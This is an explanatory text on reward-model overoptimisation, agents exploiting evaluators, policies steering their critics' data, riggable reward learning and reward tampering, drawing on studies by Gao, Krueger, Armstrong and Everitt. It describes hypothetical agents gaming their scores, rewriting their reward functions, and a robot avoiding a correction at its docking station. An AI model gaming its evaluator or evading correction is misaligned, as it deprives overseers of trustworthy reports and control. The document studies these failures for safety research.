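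Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

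They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, so it is the planning loop without the prediction step. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To put both on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved from the original policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

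KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of this divergence and R for the gold model's score, set to zero for the original policy, the fitted curves were

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β have different values for each method and each proxy model. Both curves rise at first and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). As an illustration with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25 give these results for best-of-n:

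| Responses sampled | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising after the true score peaks, so an engineer who watches only the proxy can't tell that the true score has started to fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond a fit to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's scores, so an engineer can't use the curves to work out the true score from the proxy's.

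### Why the true score peaks and then falls

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this shape. Let the proxy's score be the true score X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed around zero. The average true score of responses with proxy score x is then

x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real. When the robot chose among ten equally good routes, Var(X) was zero and the whole gain was noise. The real fraction of the gain can't be negative, so this kind of noise can make the true score improve less than the proxy's score, but it can't explain a fall in the true score.

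Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. Light optimisation then favours moderately long answers, which really are better, but stronger optimisation favours answers longer than any in the data. Once extra length starts to make answers worse, each further increase in the proxy's score lowers the true one. The true score peaks where the harm from such features begins to outweigh the remaining real improvement.

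This account links β in the formulas to failures on unfamiliar responses, and links the amount by which α falls short of the proxy's slope to ordinary noise. It fits the finding that β fell steadily as the proxy models grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. But the experiments did not separate the two kinds of error directly, so the division is an interpretation.

More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Penalizing divergence from the original policy, a popular safeguard, had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

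A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. When the policy had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the true score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was almost unchanged. This counts against the idea that a more capable policy always finds more of an evaluator's mistakes. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They expected that the curves might not hold for models that could.

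They also calculated what would happen if engineers retrained the proxy on fresh labels at regular intervals. Dividing the same total distance d into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, would add

βd log k

to the true score. Four stages would add about 1.39βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same at each stage and that distances add up. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining would not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

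Direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model, produce similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is firmer than the evidence for the logarithm. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have worsened it, which suggests that removing one known bias leaves others to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. An engineer would need that law to decide how many labels to buy.

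The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. These curves measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Should an agent aim for high scores?

Some alignment researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent that aims for whatever an evaluator rates highly. Suppose the delivery robot contains a model of the building's manager and aims for plans that this model rates highly. A prompt delivery would earn a good rating, but a plan with some odd detail might make the model output an enormous number, and an agent that aims only for a high rating will prefer that plan. On this argument, a simpler goal doesn't help, because even an evaluator of flower planting would misjudge some possible plans. A smarter evaluator helps only if it stays ahead of the search. The design also has one part of the system spend its effort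 looking for mistakes that another part is trying to avoid.

The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about the deliveries themselves. It would still predict and score plans, but its values would also shape which plans it thought of. Similarly, someone choosing a restaurant may picture three meals and pick the most appealing, without searching for whichever description of a meal would appeal to them most. An agent that knew its judgement was fallible would also have a reason to avoid searches likely to turn up misleading plans. The objection is to what a finished agent aims for, and does not rule out using an evaluator's scores to train it.

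Two commenters in the discussion of adversarial robustness debate this using a thought experiment. An agent has learned to value diamonds, but its value function also assigns value to "liemonds", an invented substitute that is much easier to make in large quantities. The pessimist expects a capable agent to discover liemonds because they offer a far higher score and its planner searches for high scores. The optimist replies that the agent would ask how to make diamonds, and that studying geology or visiting jewellers would lead it to diamonds. On this view, the agent has no particular reason to look for loopholes in its own idea of a diamond, because training never rewarded it for doing so.

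The pessimist answers that someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that computers could simulate them later, although nothing in that person's past rewarded such a plan. A good general planner can reach strange conclusions from familiar values. This is a fair reply to the claim that an agent will stick to what worked before, but it does not show that the person was looking for errors in their own values. They might endorse the plan on reflection.

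The two agree about one design, an agent that runs a tree search and takes whichever action its value function scores highest. The optimist accepts that such an agent is optimising for its value function, so the argument against aiming for high scores applies in full to the loop described above. They still disagree about whether capable agents must work that way.

The pessimist also considers a softer rule, which samples a possible future h with probability

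P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

where U is the evaluator's score, T is a small positive number and the sum runs over all possible futures h′. This agent does not always take the best-scoring future, but the rule offers little protection. With T = 0.1, a future wrongly scored at 3 is about 485 million times as likely as one correctly scored at 1.

Drawing the proposals from a model of sensible plans protects the agent much better. Best-of-n can make any response at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy. If the proposer would produce a particular misleading plan once in a billion attempts, choosing the best of 60,000 gives that plan less than one chance in 16,000. This supports the optimist, since the plans an agent tends to think of limit which errors it can exploit. But Gao and colleagues sampled from an ordinary language model this way, and the true score still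 eventually fell. Drawing from sensible plans can exclude rare, bizarre ones but still include common ones that the evaluator slightly overrates.

### What training teaches the actor

An agent that doesn't want high scores might still learn to exploit the evaluator, because the evaluator helped to train it. The pessimist makes this argument about actor-critic systems. If gradients flow from the value function into the actor, they carry information about the value function's mistakes. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, for example, training will strengthen whatever in the actor leads to blue diamonds. An actor that later finds a bucket of blue paint may then start painting, without examining the critic or knowing that the critic is wrong.

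The optimist replies that the actor follows tendencies that past feedback strengthened and does not query the critic when it acts. If the agent never made counterfeit money in training, the critic never rewarded counterfeiting, so the actor never learned to seek it out, even if the critic would have scored it highly.

This reply works best for an actor that learns only from states it has really visited. It is weaker for DDPG and TD3, whose critics also supply a gradient towards actions the robot has not tried. It is weaker still for an actor that trains on imagined futures, because the agent can then receive feedback on situations that have never occurred. Ha and Schmidhuber trained such a policy with an evolutionary algorithm, which passed no gradients from the simulator to the policy. Selecting the policies that scored best in imagined games was enough to produce ones that exploited the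 simulator's errors. Their experiment therefore supports the pessimist's conclusion and shows that it does not depend on gradients. Because the policy could not reflect on its simulator, the experiment leaves open whether an agent that can reflect on its own planning would avoid such mistakes.

Correcting the critic may not undo what the actor has learned. The pessimist describes an actor that finds a loophole and is rewarded for it until human labels correct the critic. The correction doesn't penalise the actor's general tendency to try loopholes, and the next one it finds strengthens that tendency again. The optimist expects the tendency to weaken relative to others that earn reward more steadily. Training could also penalise the actor whenever people reject an outcome that the critic scored highly, though the pessimist suspects this would make the actor explore less. Neither offers an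 experiment, and whether the tendency persists probably depends on how often the actor finds a new loophole.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with what training rewards, such as a tool that only inspects the system. On this view, engineers who keep a second evaluator out of both training and planning have a better chance of noticing when the first one's scores have become meaningless.

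Another answer in the same discussion cites people as proof that safe agents don't need flawless values. People have inconsistent values and can be manipulated, yet they mostly manage because they don't hunt for the inputs that would mislead them most. The comparison is encouraging for agents that consider a handful of plans, but less so for a machine that scores a million before each move, since a planner can come across a misleading plan without looking for it, as the robot did with the loading bay. Considering fewer plans would reduce that risk, but the robot would also miss some good routes.

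## How a policy shapes the data that trains its critic

When a robot learns from its own experience, its policy determines which states it visits. The critic learns from those states, and the policy learns from the critic's scores. This loop affects which of the critic's errors persist.

### Errors about what the policy avoids

Suppose the building has two lifts. The robot delivers on time in 90% of trips by the west lift and 60% of trips by the east lift. Each on-time delivery earns 1 point, and the critic scores each lift by its average points per trip so far. The robot tries each lift once, then always takes whichever lift has the higher score.

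The west lift happens to stick on its first trip and scores 0, while the east lift works and scores 1. Both scores are wrong, but the robot corrects only the east lift's score, which falls towards 0.6 as the robot takes that lift every day. The score never reaches 0, because the average includes the first success. The robot therefore never goes back to the west lift, whose score stays at 0 even though it is the better lift. This happens to 6% of robots (0.1 × 0.6). A more sophisticated agent might avoid an experience on purpose to keep its values as they are, but this robot just follows its scores.

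Some random exploration would fix the problem, but slowly. If the robot picks a lift at random on one trip in 20, it rides in the west lift about once every 40 trips. Two successes there, which take about 80 trips, would raise the score to 0.67, and the robot would start choosing the west lift again.

Researchers who study human learning call this pattern the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that sampling less after a bad result is enough to cause it. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. After these extra draws, a first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across all learners, the final average is −0.141, and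 58.7% end up below zero, even though each learner simply averages its payoffs. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but the robot takes no more samples of the west lift, so its bias remains.

More careful statistics only partly help. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, which start from a correct prior and give small samples less weight. Their beliefs average the prior mean however the sample size is chosen. But if both the prior and the payoffs are normally distributed and favourable beliefs lead to larger samples, most of these learners still end up with beliefs below that mean.

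*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* models a learner that chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The learner tends to get stuck with the safe option when it gives recent payoffs a lot of weight or nearly always picks the option it rates highest.

A neural network can also be wrong about actions that do appear in its data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) points out that each action influences training in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. The critic may therefore give poor estimates for the current policy's actions if the data rarely includes them.

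*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the data an agent collects can suit that agent much better than an identical one. In its experiments, pairs of identical networks learned Atari games from the same stream of data, but only one network in each pair chose the actions. The other, passive network generally failed to learn adequately, even though the data was good enough for the active one. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active network rated highest, but agreed less about other actions. After 100 million training steps, they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. A likely reason is that the active network tries the actions it overrates, and the results correct its estimates, while the passive network's own overestimates go untested.

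### When visiting a state does not correct its value

In the lift example, each trip reveals the true payoff of the lift the robot took, which helps correct any overestimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this "corrective feedback". They argue that critics trained by bootstrapping often lack it, because their targets contain estimates for other states. If those estimates are wrong, more visits to a state only fit the critic more closely to the wrong target.

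Their example is a tree with seven states. From the root, the agent goes left or right, then left or right again, and receives a reward only at one of the four leaves. A policy that chooses left and right equally often visits the root in every episode, but each leaf in only a quarter of them. The root's value depends on the two middle states, whose values depend on the leaves, so the critic updates the root most often while the values beneath it are still wrong. The critic also generalises between states that look alike, so a wrong update at one can spoil a correct value at another. Updating the leaves first and working up to the root corrects the values in a few rounds.

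In a family of larger trees with 2^H states, Kumar and colleagues prove that Q-learning on the policy's own data can need a number of update rounds at least proportional to γ^(−H). This holds even when the critic can represent the correct values almost perfectly and has access to every transition. The growth is exponential in H but slow when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.9, γ^(−H) is about 8 for H = 20 and about 38,000 for H = 100.

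They also tested a small problem for which they knew the correct values. For long periods of training, the policy tended to visit states more often where the critic's error was growing. When they trained the critic on true values instead, visiting a state reduced the error. Their remedy, DisCor, estimates how wrong each target is and gives more weight to stored transitions with reliable targets. They report that its final success rate on several simulated manipulation tasks was 50% higher than SAC's.

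### Does training reward steering the critic?

A policy that influences its critic's data need not have any incentive to do so. Write θ for the policy's parameters, w for the critic's, and J for the average score that the critic gives the policy. A small change in θ affects J in two ways:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂w)(dw/dθ)

The first term is the change in score with the critic held fixed. The second is the change in score that comes through the data, because a different policy visits different states and so trains a different critic. Standard actor-critic methods compute only the first term. They treat w as a constant while they update the policy, so the update does not reward the policy for causing the critic to give higher scores.

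The influence can still build up as a side effect, even though no update rewards the robot for changing the reward model. Once the reward model favours slow drives past the manager's desk, as in the earlier example, training produces more of them, and the reward model is then trained on more ratings of slow drives.

In some cases, ordinary reinforcement learning does reward a policy for influencing its reward model. If engineers retrain the reward model on Tuesday night and the robot's return for Tuesday includes Wednesday's scores, the policy is rewarded for how its behavior on Tuesday changed the reward model. Selection among many learners can also reward this influence, even when each learner's own training ignores it. Suppose fifty robots each have a reward model that engineers retrain on ratings of that robot's own trips, and every week the engineers copy the policies with the highest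 scores. If one robot happened to shift its reward model in its favor by driving slowly past the desk, the engineers copy its policy, and its successors make the same slow drives.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift refers to changes that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

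In the first of two deliberately simple tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error at every step, so this strategy lowers the total error in the long run if the other number's variance is greater than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent should not produce this strategy, because the benefit arrives one step after the prediction that caused it.

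The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but lowers the next reward by a full point. The agent has a discount factor of zero, so it should always defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the learner has started to give up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

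Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests. The reward and the inner learning rule were unchanged, so the outer selection revealed the incentive.

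Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection took place after every step, so the longer period over which selection usually acts, compared with each learner's own updates, may not fully explain the result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between cooperating now and having a better score, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time. An agent that switches to defecting gains half a point on the first step but loses half a point on each later step, while a steady cooperator stays at zero.

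They checked these two explanations separately. An outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over several steps also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. For the correlation, they tested Q-learning with no outer loop, and 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. This still happened in runs of 50,000 steps. When such an agent switches to defection, it gains once and then loses repeatedly, which lowers its score for defecting until it switches back.

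That result is only a limited warning about relying on a short horizon. The Q-learning agents failed only when Krueger and colleagues gave them an artificial memory of a bad defection and started them in the state that follows cooperation. Otherwise, they always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training, although in small populations with selection at every step it still occurred up to 20% of the time. None of the 30 Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time under swapping.

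Context swapping failed in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation. A small network predicted which of ten types of article a user would click. Showing a user an article increased interest in its topic among users of that type, and users came back more often when the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without it, those trained with it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Context swapping probably failed because the copies of the user population came to differ, so a prediction that suited one copy no longer suited another.

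Krueger and colleagues built the drift into this simulation, so it shows that selection can speed up drift, not how common drift is on real news sites. They also did not test a policy's influence on a learned critic, but the same reasoning applies if the selection score comes from an evaluator that each policy helped to train. In the example of the fifty robots, engineers could remove this particular incentive by selecting on independently measured delivery times.

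### Learning what to aim for while acting

In the cases so far, the agent could affect how well its critic estimated success, but not what counted as success. Some agents learn the reward function while they act, for example by asking people what they want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study when such an agent can steer its learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Their agent knows how its actions affect what it will learn and plans accordingly, unlike the policies that influenced their critics as a side effect.

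In the running example, a child asks one parent what career to pursue. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts a reward function that gives a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", it adopts one that gives a reward of 1, because becoming a doctor is harder. The child settles the question by asking either parent once.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Choosing whom to ask then amounts to choosing the reward function, and the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. To define this, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process assigns to reward function R after h. The expected reward function under policy π is

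Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, this average is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. The child's process is riggable because the average is the banker function if the child asks the mother and the doctor function if the child asks the father.

Now suppose the two parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". Each career then has a one-half chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the career still depends on which one the child asks, so the child isn't yet discovering a fact about the world.

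A process is uninfluenceable if it does only discover such a fact. In that case there is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, and the agent's beliefs follow from its beliefs about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The child's process has this form if the parents always agree, with both answers equally likely. The right career is already settled, and asking either parent reveals it. Asking works like Bayesian updating on a fixed but unknown fact. Before asking, the child gives "banker" a probability of one half. Afterwards the probability is either 1 or 0, with equal chance, so the expected probability is still one half. The child can decide when to find out, but no choice of questions changes the expected answer. Denrell's result that Bayesian beliefs average out to the prior mean rests on the same property. He also shows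 that most such learners can still underestimate, so a process can be free of manipulation and still often give a wrong answer.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it gets a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it gets a point if its own side loses. Each reward function has a one-half chance either way, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

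### Why a riggable learner accepts a certain loss

In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". If we change the example so that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career it adopts, then asking the father is better by both the banker function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor function (1 instead of 0). The child still asks the mother, because it compares the 9 it will get as a future banker with the 1 it will get as a future doctor, and so judges each option by a different function.

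Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some reassignment of its reward functions, by a linear map plus a constant, makes the best policy accept such a loss. A particular riggable agent may still never do this.

They also trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid. The money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. For comparison, they defined the mother's answer as correct. A second agent, the counterfactual agent, aimed for whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her.

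| Parents' answers | First agent's behaviour | Its own estimate | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

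In the first case, the agent already knows what its mother will say but walks to her anyway, because its reward function changes only when it hears her answer. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking. Until it asks, its reward function is an even mixture of the two careers, so taking the money seems worth half of 10, minus the penalty for the step. In the third, the father is closer and just as likely to say "banker", but the agent pursues the wrong career when the parents disagree.

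The counterfactual agent avoids these failures because it can't change what the mother would have said. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write its own. But if the instruction refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about its goal by writing in the envelope.

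Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent or as asking. If engineers retrain the delivery robot's reward model on the manager's new ratings, she can correct mistakes, but an agent that understood this arrangement would have a reason to influence her ratings. These failures are easy to see in the grid because the agents' beliefs about their reward function were part of the state they planned over. The grid does not show how often agents with less self-knowledge would find the same strategies.

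### Predictors that supply their own labels

In the lift example, a single ride in the west lift would have given the critic new evidence. The critic would be harder to correct if it were trained on its own output as the label. Steven Byrnes proposes that something like this happens in human brains, and phobias are a natural place to look for it.

Avoidance alone may partly explain why fears persist. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, participants saw 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, which was meant to make one bag seem better. They then chose freely. Participants could win money in one experiment and lose it in the other. The false impression showed signs of lasting only in the experiment with losses. This fits the idea that avoidance preserves mistaken fears,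 although losing a little money is very different from having a phobia.

Byrnes's hypothesis would also cover people who do meet harmless spiders. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes a learned predictor of a visceral reaction, such as the physical arousal that goes with fear. The predictor can also trigger the reaction it predicts, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". When someone sees a garden spider, the predictor predicts arousal and causes it, which confirms the prediction. Nothing else in the brain signals that this spider did not merit the reaction. Byrnes connects this with what the writer Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors".

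A simple learning rule shows what would follow. Let p be the predicted arousal, y the arousal that serves as the label, and α the learning rate:

p ← p + α(y − p)

If the label y comes from outside the predictor and is zero for a harmless spider, with α = 0.1 a prediction of 1 falls to about 0.12 after 20 encounters. If y is the predictor's own output, then y = p, so the correction is zero and the prediction stays at 1 however many spiders the person meets. If 1% of each label comes from outside and the rest from the predictor, the prediction is still 0.98 after 20 encounters and about 0.37 after 1,000. Bootstrapping preserves errors less strongly because its targets also include real rewards and discount the later estimate, which is why the loading bay's inflated value slowly fell.

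Byrnes says the predictor might update anyway, but that it may not do so even after thousands of repetitions, and that a cure might need carefully designed exposure therapy. His hypothesis is about brains, and he offers no experiment that distinguishes it from ordinary slow learning. It is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with fears that either fade or persist.

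## When an agent would protect its evaluator and when it would rewrite it

Suppose an agent earns a true reward of 1 per step for honest work, and its evaluator reports this accurately. The agent can also rewrite the evaluator to report 10 per step, but the true reward is then 0. A constant reward of r per step has a discounted total of r/(1 − γ), or 10r when γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises future reports will rewrite its evaluator, because that yields a total of 100 instead of 10. An agent that scores both futures with its present evaluator will keep working, since it scores working at 10 and rewriting at 0.

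Both agents can predict exactly what the rewrite would do, and they differ only in which evaluator they use to score the prediction. The second agent uses its current evaluator (current-function evaluation), as Byrnes's agent does when it considers breaking open the wall behind the reward button.

Daniel Dewey described agents of this second kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His observation-utility agent has a utility function U that scores whole histories of actions and observations. It picks the action a with the highest expected score:

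Σ_h P(h | a) U(h)

A reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it receives, so faked rewards count as much as genuine ones. Dewey's agent instead applies a utility function U to its whole history, including any tampering, and U can give that history a low score whatever rewards followed. In a second version, which Dewey called a value learner, the agent doesn't know U, so it averages over candidate utility functions, weighting each by its probability given the history.

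Similar ideas appeared in work on programs that change their own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that if an agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value, it will not modify its utility function.

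### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Using the present evaluator is not enough to keep an agent from harmful changes. It must also foresee that it would behave differently afterwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, separate these two requirements by comparing three agents. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in control. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts what its changed self would really do. In the opening example, they would value the two options as follows:

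| Agent | Evaluator that scores the future | Value of rewriting | Value of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | 100 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Present | 0 | 10 |

The ignorant agent expects to carry on with honest work after the rewrite, so it is indifferent and may do either.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that enters its moves as text and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than issue this command at every step, because doing so gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), from any starting point. The program then has no incentive to win at chess. In the worst case, its only incentive is to keep running so that it continues to receive the maximum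 score, which could make it hard to stop. An ignorant program has no incentive either to use the command or to avoid it, and it might likewise damage its own circuits.

The realistic program leaves its utility function alone, because a successor that rates every position as equally good would win fewer games. More generally, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and now considers a successor that would choose suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this successor has a lower expected value than the present policy, and an agent that chooses optimally will not adopt it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as one that speeds up its calculations.

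Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions are self-modifications. Their result also covers only changes to the utility function, not to the information that goes into it. The chess program's original utility function is the reward it receives, so even a realistic version might alter the chessboard program to give high rewards for games it hasn't won.

### An agent that guards a bad evaluator

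The same calculation works against the designers when the present evaluator is wrong. For the robot that waves a label in front of the scanner, the present reward function gives 10 points for waving and 1 point for scanning once before handing over the parcel. If engineers have a correction ready at the docking station, and the robot knows that it would hand over parcels properly after receiving it, a realistic robot compares 1 with 10 and stays away from the station. It would give up almost 9 points to avoid the correction.

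The robot can't distinguish this correction from sabotage by asking which future is better, because its only standard for judging futures is the reward function that the engineers want to replace. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a realistic agent may also resist learning. If engineers intend its utility function to change as it learns about their wishes, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own random exploration, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

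### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) looked for designs that avoid tampering without this resistance. They used causal influence diagrams, graphs whose nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the things those decisions may affect and the rewards the agent maximises. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the agent has the goal.

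An ordinary reinforcement learner with a changeable reward function has a short chain of this kind, from its action to its next reward function to its next reward. Write S_t for the state at time t and Θ_t for the settings of the reward function at that time. The ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps. Current-function evaluation at time k replaces this with the sum of

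R(S_t; Θ_k)

The settings Θ_k are already fixed when the agent acts, so the short chain disappears. But a longer chain remains if the agent considers how it will behave later. Its action affects its next reward function, which affects its next action, which affects the states that its present reward function scores. The agent can therefore gain by keeping its reward function unchanged. A different agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions using its present reward function. This assumption removes the longer chain, so the agent has no reason to protect or change its reward function.

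Everitt and colleagues apply this to a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects it. Two other squares act as switches that change the reward for each rock or diamond between −1 and +1. The behaviour of an optimal agent depends on its objective:

| What the agent maximises | Behaviour |
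|---|---|
| The rewards it will observe | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, allowing for later changes in its behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, ignoring such changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds after the correction |

These are deductions about ideal agents, not results from training. The agent in the last row collects diamonds because its route leads past the user. It has no reason to seek her out, so designers would have to bring corrections to it. It can also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area that it must remove after the correction.

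This agent follows the same rule as the ignorant agent of 2016. The earlier paper treats the agent's indifference as a danger because the agent may damage itself, while the later paper treats it as a benefit because it leaves people free to correct the agent. Both assessments are right. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

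The deductions also rest on assumptions that could fail outside the grid. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour. If others can inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another is that the reward function's settings carry no information about how the world works. If they do, an agent that plans for later changes might alter its reward function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

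Another option is an agent that tries to learn the intended reward function, so that it can plan for corrections and welcome them. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows she is trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, the agent's only possible incentive to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This could still be harmful, since the agent might forcibly interrogate someone about their preferences. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so the designers must specify how feedback relates to them. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

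### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a learner that treats reward as evidence about what people want. A person or program with the true utility function looks at the state and issues a reward. The agent receives this reward through a sensor, which may be intact or which the agent may have altered to report something else.

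The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) for all the utility functions that give s the value r yields C(r | s), the probability that s really deserves r. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

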